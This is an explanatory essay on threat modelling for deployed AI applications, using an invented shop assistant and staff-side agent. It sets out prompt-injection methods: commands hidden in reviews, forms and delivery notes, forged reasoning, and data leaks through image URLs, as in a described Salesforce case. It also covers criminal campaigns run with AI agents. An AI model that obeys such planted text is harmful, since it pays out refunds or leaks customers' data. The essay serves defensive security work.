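# Threat models and attack surfaces of individually deployed AI applications

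## What a deployed AI application consists of, and what makes it attackable

An AI application is a product that an organisation builds around a language model for a particular purpose, such as answering a shop's customers or searching a firm's own documents. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next, a piece at a time. Few organisations train their own. Most rent one over the internet from a *model provider*, a company that trains and serves models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and add their own instructions, data and software. The *developer* is whoever builds, runs and is responsible for the resulting application.

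These applications have the weaknesses of any website, and a stranger can also steer them with ordinary sentences. The harm this can do depends on what the application can reach. A chatbot that only talks may embarrass its owner. If it can also pay refunds or open customer records, the owner may lose money and data.

The *shop assistant* is an invented example of an AI application, used by an online furniture shop. It runs in a chat window on the shop's website and handles 20,000 conversations a month. It looks up orders and answers questions using the shop's web pages, including product pages that carry customer reviews. It also issues refunds of up to £50 without human approval; larger ones go to staff. The assistant keeps track of a conversation while it lasts and stores nothing for the next one. The shop's own programmers built it on a rented model, so the shop is the developer.

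The shop also runs a *staff-side agent*. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out several actions in a row. This one opens each enquiry form submitted through the website, finds the sender in the customer records, reads what seems relevant there, and writes a summary that staff open in their browsers. Customers never talk to the agent directly, but anyone on the internet can submit a form for it to read.

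### One message, from the browser to the model and back

Suppose a customer writes to the shop assistant that a shelf in her new bookcase arrived cracked, and asks for a partial refund. Her browser sends the message to the shop's server, which puts together the *context*, all the text the model reads before it answers.

The model's input starts with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model and that users normally don't see. Here it sets out the assistant's tone and the refund policy. The input also includes descriptions of the *tools*, which are functions the model may call, such as the order lookup or the refund. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives refunds for lost orders as one of its examples. The conversation so far comes next. The model retains nothing between requests, so the server resends the history each time. Some applications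 also save notes from conversations and add them to later ones. The last part comes from *retrieval*, which means fetching documents and placing them in the context so that the model can answer from them. A search for damaged bookcases brings up the returns policy and the bookcase's product page, including its reviews.

The server sends all this to the model provider and receives a tool call, a short structured text that names the order lookup and gives the order number. The model does not run the tool itself. As OpenAI describes the cycle, the application offers the tools, receives a call, runs its own code, sends the result back in a second request, and then receives either an answer or another call. Here, the shop's code finds the order and returns the record, the model replies with a call for a £30 refund, the code issues the refund, and after a third request the model writes the sentence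 that the customer reads.

By that third request the context holds text from several hands:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Part that an outsider could have written |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shop's programmers | None |
| Returns policy | The shop's staff | None |
| Product page | The shop's staff and past customers | The reviews |
| Conversation | The customer and the model | The customer's messages |
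| Order record | The shop's software and the customer | The delivery note typed at checkout |

*Untrusted content* is any text in the context that someone other than the developer could have written. The last row is easy to overlook because an order record comes from the shop's own database, but one of its fields holds whatever the customer typed. Many conversations therefore involve the model provider, the developer, the user and a fourth party, the outside authors whose text the application fetches.

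### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A chat window shows separate turns, but software joins all the messages into a single string, which the model continues. OpenAI publishes the format of this string for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. Each message starts with a marker and the name of a role, followed by the text and a closing marker. The *system* role carries basic settings, and *developer* carries what most people call the system prompt, along with the tool descriptions. *User* carries the person's messages, *assistant* the model's own output, and *tool* whatever a tool returned. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order, from *system* down to *tool*.

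Users normally cannot type the real role markers, because the provider's software inserts them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on these markers to identify the source of text. The researchers wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each role label, then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on user messages from 200 real conversations, which they had relabelled as tool output. In four models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. Inside these models, text that sounds like a user's request is represented as one even when it is labelled as tool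 output.

The same measurement correlates with whether attacks work. Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise web pages in which they had hidden a command to upload the file. They wrapped the same command in 212 different framings, some of which simply labelled the text as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

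Four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters are a narrow basis for a claim about language models in general, and framings that raise the measurement might also persuade the model in some other way. A second experiment partly addresses the second problem. The researchers wrote false justifications in the style of a model's own reasoning and inserted them in users' messages. When another model reworded the justifications to remove that style but keep the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

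Training helps models resist injected commands. In one of their tests, plain commands hidden in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on every model except a small one, where they worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%. Ye and colleagues have since noted that the leading closed models now mostly resist this forgery, but they think these models do so by discounting text that resembles reasoning, including their own reasoning, and still do not rely on the labels. Current models therefore often keep instructions and data apart, but nothing in their construction guarantees it.

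### The likeness to SQL injection, and its limit

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. A website that looks up orders sends its database a command in a language called SQL. If the site pastes whatever the visitor typed as an order number into that command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database may return every customer's orders. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) compares the two problems, since in both the developer's commands and the outsider's input are sent together, and the attacker hides a command in the input.

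Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database can never interpret the text as a command, whatever it contains. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

A database treats commands and values differently by design, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Labels or training can add a distinction between instructions and data, but they don't change that process. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that comparing the two attacks is therefore dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. He instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked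 into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable, which is why the agency's advice centres on limiting the damage.

That is a judgement about current models, and David C says only that full mitigation may never come. Ye and colleagues treat how to train a model with clean internal boundaries as an open question. Anyone building an application today has to use existing models.

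### Prompt attacks, injections and jailbreaks

A *prompt attack* is any text written to make a model depart from its intended behaviour. Pfister and colleagues at the security company Lakera prefer this term to "prompt injection" because some authors use the latter only for planted text. They split an attack into a *payload*, which is what the attacker wants done, and a *trigger*, which is the technique that makes the model more likely to do it, such as role-play or disguised spelling.

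In a *direct prompt injection*, the application's user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might try to persuade the shop assistant to ignore its refund policy. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants the text in content that the application later reads, so they never need to use the chat window. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. An attacker could plant text in the furniture shop's reviews, delivery notes and enquiry forms in the same way.

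A *jailbreak* is a prompt attack on the model provider's safety rules, such as those against helping to make weapons. Simon Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people confused the two terms. He wrote that prompt injection exists only where an application joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, a study of chatbot plugins on public websites, distinguish the two attacks by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves a user and the model provider whose safeguards the user wants to get past. A prompt injection involves three parties: the trusted provider, the trusted developer, and an untrusted outsider, who may be the application's user or the author of something it reads.

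A harmless sentence can therefore be an attack. Asking for a short computer program is ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot, but a user who asks the shop assistant for one gets free programming at the shop's expense. A request to refund order 1184 is legitimate when the buyer types it but an attack when it appears in a product review. The provider has no rule against either request, so its safety training gives the model no reason to refuse them, and only the developer knows when they are out of place.

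Writers use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes jailbreaking as something that can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one. Some attacks are both. For example, a customer who gets a shop's assistant to write a phishing email breaks both the provider's rules and the shop's. The distinction is still useful because it tells the developer whose rules are at stake and who can enforce them.

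### Threat model, attack surface and trust boundary

A *threat model* is a written account of what is worth protecting, who would attack it, by which routes, and what the developer does about each. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish three terms that such documents tend to blur together. A vulnerability is a weakness, a threat is a harmful event that the weakness makes possible, and risk combines likelihood, exposure and impact. If the shop's refund tool accepted any order number from anyone, that would be a vulnerability. A month of refunds to the wrong people would be the threat, and the risk would depend on how likely that was and what it would cost. They add that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, so a list of bad phrases is little help in judging risk.

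An application's *attack surface* is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For the shop assistant, the ways in are the chat window, the review form and the delivery note, and the ways out are its replies and the refund tool. For the staff-side agent, the enquiry form is a way in, and the summary page may be a way out.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data passes from a party the developer does not control to one that the developer does. The customer's message crosses one when it reaches the shop's server. A review crosses one when the website stores it, perhaps months before any model reads it. The model's tool call also crosses one, because it comes from the provider's computers and untrusted content may have shaped it before the shop's code acts on it.

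### What the provider secures and what it leaves to the developer

Providers supply some of an application's defenses. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, scans for injection attempts, and adds protections such as link checks and sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off space). Any application that uses the model benefits from the training, but a sandbox on the provider's side has no effect on the shop's refund code. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* concedes that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked even if a developer follows all its advice. Only the developer can choose which message a text goes in, and OpenAI advises keeping untrusted text out of the developer message because the model gives that message precedence over the user's.

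Cloud companies divide responsibility in much the same way. Microsoft separates AI products into platform, application and usage layers, and generally makes whoever performs a layer's tasks responsible for securing it. On its own cloud, Microsoft secures the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and the platform's safeguards. Customers remain accountable for their data and for the risk of prompt injection.

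The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, divides responsibility in a case similar to the furniture shop's, where a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating its customers' systems from one another. The application developer is responsible for checking input and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and responding to the incident. The furniture shop both built and deployed its assistant, so it has the responsibilities of both the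 developer and the deploying organisation.

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but its own table marks retrieved documents as "shared" when a company builds on a rented platform. This exception is awkward because those documents carry the reviews in the shop assistant. The framework also leaves the consequences of failing in these duties to contracts and the law. Courts may assign liability before contracts do. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its policy on bereavement fares, although no attacker was involved.

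## Who attacks a single application, and what they gain

A language model on its own holds no customer records and cannot pay anyone. The furniture shop gave its two applications those abilities, so someone who wants money or data has a reason to attack the applications rather than the model provider. Emma Stevens, a threat adviser at the security company Bitsight, writes in *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* that what a model can do may matter more than what it can say.

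The application is also likely to be easier to attack than the model provider. A large provider employs full-time security staff, while a furniture shop may have two programmers who also maintain the checkout. The provider's safety training does not protect the shop against fraudulent refunds.

Attackers need only modest skill. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) describes an attacker who can only type into a chat window and knows almost nothing about the model behind it. The paper leaves out methods that need a lot of computing power, because earlier research found that most real attacks on machine-learning systems use simple techniques. The attacker it describes may want to corrupt what the application says or does, read private data, or take the service down.

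### What an attack is worth

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for when an attack is profitable. The paper assumes the attacker is a competent criminal group that wants money and has a limited budget. An *exploit* is a working method of using a flaw.

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

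Suppose an attacker can make £0.50 from each user of an application that has 10,000 users, so the attack brings in at most £5,000. If finding the flaw and building the exploit takes £20,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses at least £15,000 and has no reason to start. If it costs £500, the attacker earns up to £4,500. The attack would need 40,000 users to break even at the higher cost and 1,000 at the lower.

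These figures are invented, but they show why criminals have usually preferred popular software. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding it, which takes work whether the program has a thousand users or a million. Carlini and colleagues expect a flaw to cost less to find in an application with a thousandth as many users, but not a thousand times less. Much obscure software was never well protected, but attacking it wasn't worth the trouble.

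Language models can lower the cost of finding flaws in small applications. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 for each real flaw, not counting the time spent checking. The researchers still thought this unprofitable, because the average reward for reporting a flaw of this type was $501 at companies with millions of users, and a flaw in a tiny extension would be worth far less.

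An attacker can tolerate a tool that is often wrong. If a tenth of the attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the proceeds. The shop, by contrast, could not run an assistant that misled a tenth of its customers.

Attackers can also use models to make more money from each victim. In half a million Enron emails, a conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than one in twenty wrong, but it cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the scanning tool. A stronger model read all of one employee's messages and worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague, which an attacker could use for blackmail and a search for card numbers would miss. The shop's records are less revealing, but they include delivery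 notes and complaints, which a model could search for the few customers worth defrauding individually.

The paper is about software in general, not company chatbots. One of the flawed extensions was an AI application, though. It sent pictures to an AI service to be described and put the descriptions into the web page unchecked, so a picture with code written on it could make the browser run that code. The paper's assessment of models also dates from May 2025, when the researchers considered them worse than experts at finding and using flaws. They had tried to get the model to build working exploits for the extensions, but gave up.

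### What the break-ins of 2026 add

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were completing that step against ordinary companies. The Israeli security firm Gambit recovered a server belonging to an attacker who wrote short instructions in Chinese and left most of the work to three open-source agent programs. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* reports that the agents compromised 27 organisations to varying degrees in five days in September (Reuters gives 25). Successful break-ins usually took less than a day. According to the attacker's own accounts, a scan cost $25.46 on average, from $3.13 for the cheapest target to $79.31 for the most expensive.

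The gains were very uneven. The Russian outlet CNews reports in *По приказу на китайском ИИ-агенты похитили 600 тыс. банковских карт* (2026) that Gambit traced more than 600,000 valid card records to just two companies. Most of the other break-ins may have earned little or nothing. Attackers who pay a skilled person for each attempt have to guess in advance which company will be lucrative, but at $25 per attempt they can try them all.

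In October the researcher Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, another security company, described a second attacker. Reuters reported in *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* (The Business Times) that this attacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops, and broke into over 100. Fagerland estimated the cost of the AI at $5,000, or about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each success. The average break-in has to earn only about $50 to cover the AI cost of every attempt, including the roughly eleven in twelve that failed.

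If it cost roughly £40 instead of £500, the invented attack above would break even at 80 users. But that result depends heavily on the assumed £0.50 per user, and how much the real campaign earned is mostly unknown. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $50 is an estimate rather than a billed amount, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information.

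The campaigns used the usual methods for attacking websites, such as SQL injection and malicious file uploads. Fagerland does not list persuading a company's chatbot to misbehave among them. The campaigns are evidence that an attacker who has never heard of the furniture shop may still try its website for a few dollars. The same agents could probably hold long conversations with the shop's assistant as cheaply, but the campaigns don't demonstrate this.

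### Six kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Goal | Cost of trying | Likely target at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | A screenshot that people will share | Minutes of typing | The assistant's replies |
| Refund or discount seeker | Cash or cheaper furniture | Minutes of typing, plus an order | The refund tool |
| Data thief | Records to sell or use for fraud | A few dollars for an automated scan, or one submitted form | The staff-side agent and the customer records |
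| Thief of model access | Free use of a paid model | An automated search for exposed keys | The shop's account with the model provider |
| Seller | More recommendations for their own product | Writing a review | The product pages that the assistant reads |
| Researcher | A reward, a publication, a reputation | Hours or days of work | Whatever gives the clearest demonstration |

The formula does not fit pranksters, since they aren't after money. Carlini and colleagues set such people aside, noting that curiosity or ideology drove some early internet attacks, as when hackers renamed the US Justice Department's website the "Department of Injustice" in 1996. Defacing a site took some technical skill, but getting a chatbot to say something embarrassing takes only a few tries, so the shop should expect pranksters first.

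A refund seeker's total gain depends on how many times the trick works. The tool limits each refund to £50 but doesn't limit the monthly total. If one attempt in twenty succeeds and each takes five minutes, the attacker makes up to £50 every hour and forty minutes, which is more than many jobs pay. The income stops when the customer's own orders run out if the tool refunds only those orders, once each, but it can continue if the tool accepts anyone's order number.

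Criminals already defraud shops, so there are people ready to take this up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure that organised retail crime as a whole costs retailers about $700,000 for every $1 billion in sales. Unit 42 also describes possible scenarios in which criminals use shopping agents for such crime, but I know of no measurement of how much money shops lose when people persuade refund bots to pay them.

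Data thieves look for records that many buyers want. In November the security company SOCRadar found a server holding 737,793 card numbers, of which 400,250 were still valid. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen*, the thieves scanned 26 affiliate and payment companies for flaws and skipped every online store that did not itself receive payment details. The furniture shop would be a less attractive target for such thieves if customers typed their card numbers into a payment company's page. It would still hold customers' names, addresses and order histories, which are useful for writing convincing fraudulent messages.

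Access to a model is now worth stealing in itself. A stolen *API key*, the secret code that identifies an application to its model provider, lets the thief run a model at the owner's expense. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google saw the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than double during 2026. In October and early November, agents spent about a month collecting keys from AI applications exposed to the internet, and some of what they stole paid for their own model use. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon found that the operators had told the agents to prioritize companies' live sites over personal projects. Amazon also warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into every target in their records.

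A seller's attack may be the hardest to notice. Suppose that customers ask for a recommendation in 2,000 of the shop assistant's conversations each month, and that a chair maker's planted review sways 100 of those customers. If a fifth of the 100 buy the chair, at a profit of £30 each, the maker earns £600 a month from one review. The shop sells a chair either way, so its accounts look normal, and the customer may never learn that the shop sold a better one. Attackers can also use planted text to get money directly, for example by placing payment requests on websites that agents visit.

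Researchers look for the same flaws and report them, often for a reward. Fortune (2025) reports that the farm equipment maker Deere paid outside researchers more than $1.5 million over three years and had about 85 of them at work. Among other things, they found a directory of names and phone numbers that Deere had not meant to publish. Deere was nonetheless among the victims Reuters identified in October 2026 from the activity of Fagerland's attacker. Small companies rarely get this help. Carlini and colleagues observe that honest researchers avoid little-used software for much the same reasons as criminals, since it brings less recognition and small projects seldom offer rewards or even a contact for security reports. When Carlini and colleagues wrote to the makers of the 19 flawed extensions, one replied.

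### What criminals say to one another

Criminals advertise and swap advice on underground forums, and security companies read these to learn what is coming. Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 forums from February through August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* gives its main figures:

| Topic | Change in mentions over the period |
|---|---|
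| Jailbreaking | Up by roughly three quarters |
| AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools) | Up 67% |
| AI in general | Up 45% |
| Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT | Down 8.7% |
| Phishing | Down 8.5% |
| Ransomware | Down 49% |

Comparing AI terms with ordinary crime vocabulary was a sensible check, since a busier forum would raise every count. But the comparison is imperfect, because police takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware talk. The 67% is also hard to apply to attacks on single applications because it combines three subjects. A criminal who asks how to get an agent to write code is counted along with one who plans to hide commands in a shop's reviews. Jailbreaking, the biggest topic, is about getting around the provider's rules, and a lot of it comes from criminals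 who want a model to help them with other crimes.

*Weaponized AI* (2026), by the security company Trellix, examines seven advertisements from the first half of 2026. A chatbot called MessiahGPT, whose operators say it has no ethical limits, starts at $8 a month. An automated buyer pays between $0.50 and $35 for a stolen Claude login session, depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance is left. Another seller offers a program called APEX AI that takes a company's web address and returns a plan for a ransomware attack.

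Trellix calls all this operational rather than speculative, but an advertisement doesn't show that a product works or that anyone is buying it. Trellix says it cannot verify whether APEX AI delivers what it promises, or whether MessiahGPT is the specially trained model it is claimed to be. Bitsight likewise cannot verify a seller's claim that a scanning tool made 1,072 findings on 199 machines. The prices are better evidence, at least where there are active buyers, and they point to a market in model access and in tools for breaking into conventional systems. Trellix describes little that is aimed at a shop's chatbot.

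Both companies sell protection against the threats they count, and there are other reasons to check the numbers in this field. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026) reports that the threat intelligence company Flashpoint tracked over 1.5 billion criminal discussions of AI, with activity peaking at about 6 million in December 2025. Twelve months at that peak would total 72 million, so the two figures must count different things.

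Forums may also give a poor picture of the most dangerous attackers. Sophos, another security company, noticed forum members asking each other for help with basic setup. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found that less able criminals get substandard results from AI, while sophisticated ones use it to build highly effective platforms. Check Point Research found that more capable operations steer agents with carefully structured documents, while forum members mostly use loose prompts.

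The order of events in 2026 supports this. In March, Flashpoint's Ian Gray said that criminals were not yet using AI widely in their operations because they were struggling to combine separate tools into one reliable process. In June, Rapid7 still described AI mainly as a way for criminals to save time and effort. By September, one person was running the whole process with three free programs. Gambit and Fagerland learned of the attackers they studied from servers those attackers had left exposed, not from forum posts.

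### When the platform or the supplier is the better target

Criminals are still interested in large platforms. The trade in stolen Claude and ChatGPT access targets the platforms' customers, and the best-funded buyers still want flaws in widely used products. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that brokers pay up to $9 million for a way into a modern smartphone that needs no action from the owner, up from $1.5 million in 2016. He concludes that finding valuable flaws is not getting cheaper, even if AI has made other flaws cheaper to find.

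His company, AISLE, sells AI tools for finding flaws, so he has an interest in the answer, but the prices he cites are hard to dismiss. They are also compatible with Carlini's argument. Vlcek accepts that AI has made shallow flaws cheap to find, "especially in code that never received serious scrutiny". The software that a furniture shop's two programmers wrote fits that description well. Gambit's attacker seems to have agreed, since he prioritized companies that ran custom-built software.

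A more serious difficulty is that many "single" applications share suppliers or code with others. The thieves SOCRadar describes attacked three payment companies instead of individual shops, and so reached the customers of many businesses. In 2025, attackers did something similar through Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records at Salesforce. Sophos describes how they used Drift's access tokens to get into those Salesforce accounts directly. Ready-made chatbot plugins also put the same code on thousands of websites.

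A shared supplier multiplies the number of users affected in the formula. The £20,000 attack lost money on one application with 10,000 users. If 100 shops of that size rent the same assistant and the flaw works on all of them, the attack reaches a million users and makes £480,000. A shop that builds its own assistant avoids this, but nobody else checks its code, and cheap scans easily find mistakes in such code. Which risk is worse depends mostly on how good the supplier is, and a small shop has few ways to judge that.

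### Who bears the loss

When someone seeking a refund succeeds, the shop loses the money. It is harder to determine who bears other losses. The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is the bereavement-fare case that CoSAI cites.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal read this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible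 for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission.

The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning follows ordinary law on careless misstatements and would be easy to apply elsewhere.

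The reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada also gives a rough guide to who bears the loss from an attack. Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on what the airline's chatbot told him. A customer who spends an hour tricking a shop's assistant into promising a free sofa would struggle to claim that. But if someone plants text in a review that makes the assistant give an honest customer the wrong returns policy, the shop would probably have to pay, because the assistant is part of its website, as Air Canada's chatbot was part of the airline's. The shop would then have to try to recover the money from an anonymous reviewer.

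It is less settled whether a supplier is also liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, but it suggests that the maker of a rented AI product cannot count on its customers to bear all the liability.

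Theft of model access first harms whoever owns the key. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen through an exposed agent and estimated that the thief used about $600,000 worth of model credits in roughly three weeks. Theft of personal data harms people who had no say in how the application worked. Either way, the company whose name is on the website gets the publicity. Reuters listed the engine manufacturer Cummins among the companies whose sites an attacker had broken into, although an outside vendor operated the website and Cummins told Reuters that it was investigating a report of a possible attack.

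## Mapping the application and ranking the threats

Besides knowing who might attack, the furniture shop's two programmers need a map of both applications to decide what to fix first. The map should show every place where an outsider's text can get in and everything that text can affect. The procedure is to draw the data flows, mark the trust boundaries, list what is worth protecting, work out who can write to each input, trace each input to the tools and outputs it can influence, and then rank the threats. Evoke Security (2025), which sells protection for AI agents, recommends doing this while the application is still being designed. The shop has already built its applications, so the programmers have to map what exists and update the map whenever they add a tool or a source of documents.

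### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram has boxes for whatever holds or processes data and arrows for the data that moves between them, and pen and paper are enough to draw one.

For the staff-side agent, the arrows trace one enquiry form from a stranger's browser to the shop's website and then to the agent's server. Other arrows link that server in both directions with the model provider and the customer records. The last arrow shows the finished summary going to a staff member's browser.

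The diagram also needs an arrow from the staff browser to the open internet, because a browser fetches a page's images from whatever addresses the page gives. If the model writes an image address into the summary, the staff member's browser contacts that address as soon as the page opens. The address can contain a customer's name and phone number, so whoever runs the server there receives them without the staff member clicking anything.

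The programmers then mark the trust boundaries. The form crosses one when it arrives, and the model's reply crosses another, since the form's author may have influenced it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security company NCC Group, treats the model itself as a possible attacker, so developers should deny it anything they would deny an attacker. The rule is strict but easy to apply. For each tool, the programmers can ask whether they would let the author of an enquiry form use it directly. They would not let a stranger search the customer records, for example, so under this rule the model should not be able to search them either.

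The arrow between the agent's server and those records is worth marking, even though by the usual definition there is no trust boundary there because the shop controls both. The agent logs in with a password that opens every record, although each form concerns one sender. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting.

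### What is worth protecting, and who can write where

The shop needs to protect the money that the refund tool can pay out, the customer records, the accuracy of what the assistant tells customers, and its account with the model provider. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would add accountability, which includes being able to reconstruct what led to an action. If the assistant pays a strange refund, the programmers will want to know which reviews were in the context, and they can find out only if their software recorded them.

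Next, the programmers ask who can write to each input. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer seven classes of attacker, sorted by access rather than motive:

- a user who can only send messages and read the answers
- a user who sends many messages and adjusts them to the responses
- someone who controls outside content that the application may later read
- someone who can tamper with a model's training data
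- someone who can tamper with fine-tuning, the extra training of a finished model
- someone who can tamper with the software or model files that a developer installs
- an insider with access to logs, prompts or settings

The shop trains no models, so it can leave the two training classes to the model provider. Insiders are harder to rule out, because anyone with a staff login can edit the returns policy, including someone who has stolen a staff password. One person can also belong to several classes. For example, an attacker could chat with the assistant to learn when it offers refunds, then write a product review based on the answers.

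Tracing an input means asking what the model can do while that text is in its context. The safe assumption is that any text in the context can influence every available tool and output. The programmers may have added reviews so that the assistant could answer questions about comfort, and the refund tool so that it could deal with damaged goods. They never meant to connect the two, but a review can influence how the assistant uses the refund tool in any conversation that retrieves it.

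The delivery note adds little risk in the chat, because the customer who wrote it could type the same words to the assistant. But it can reach the staff-side agent by a less obvious route, since that agent reads customer records, which include the delivery notes from past orders. A note typed at checkout in March can reach the agent in June, when the same person sends an ordinary enquiry, and a filter on the enquiry form would not check it.

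### The ranking

A simple way to rank the threats is by expected yearly loss:

expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × loss from each

These figures are invented. Suppose 100 conversations a month are attempts to get an undeserved refund and one in twenty works, or 60 successful attempts a year. The refund tool refunds only the signed-in customer's own orders, and each order only once. A planted review appears in 600 conversations before staff notice it, and one in ten of those ends in a £50 refund. A theft of customer records costs £60,000 in investigation, legal advice, notices to customers and lost orders.

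| Entry point | Who can write there | What it can reach | Worst result | Likelihood | Loss each time | Loss per year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry form | Anyone on the internet | All customer records and the summary page | Theft of customer records | Once in 5 years | £60,000 | £12,000 | 1 |
| Chat window | Any customer | The refund tool | Undeserved refund | 60 times a year | £50 | £3,000 | 2 |
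| Product review | Past customers | The refund tool in other people's conversations | A run of unjustified refunds | Once in 2 years | £3,000 | £1,500 | 3 |
| Delivery note | Anyone who places an order | All customer records and the summary page | Theft of customer records | Once in 50 years | £60,000 | £1,200 | 4 |
| Chat window | Any visitor | The assistant's replies | Embarrassing screenshot | 4 times a year | £200 | £800 | 5 |

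Nearly all successful attacks come through the chat window, but those attacks make up only about a fifth of the expected loss. The two routes into the staff-side agent account for more than two-thirds of it.

"Once in 5 years" is a guess, though the attack is realistic. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Sasi Levi and Noma Security planted instructions in a Salesforce web form for sales enquiries in 2025. When a Salesforce user asked the AI agent about the enquiry, the agent put the email addresses of sales contacts into an image URL, and the researchers received them. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw. Because the attackers were researchers, the case doesn't show how often criminals try this.

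The programmers can still check how much the guess matters. The form stays at the top as long as a theft happens more than once in 20 years, because one £60,000 theft every 20 years averages £3,000 a year, the same as the refunds. It may belong there even if thefts are rarer, because the shop can absorb £3,000 a year as a running cost, but a single £60,000 bill might close it.

The ranking changes if the refund tool accepts any order number and pays whoever is chatting. A fraudster then no longer runs out of orders and can automate the conversations. If the fraudster's program holds 10,000 conversations in a year, about 4% of the assistant's traffic, and one in twenty works, the fraudster collects 500 refunds worth £25,000. Undeserved refunds then cost £28,000 a year, more than twice as much as the enquiry form, and move to first place. A busy shop might not notice ten extra refunds a week.

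The programmers can settle this question by reading a few lines of their own code. They should check facts like this before they argue about likelihoods, because they cannot produce a reliable figure for thefts per year by reasoning alone.

### What the published lists are good for

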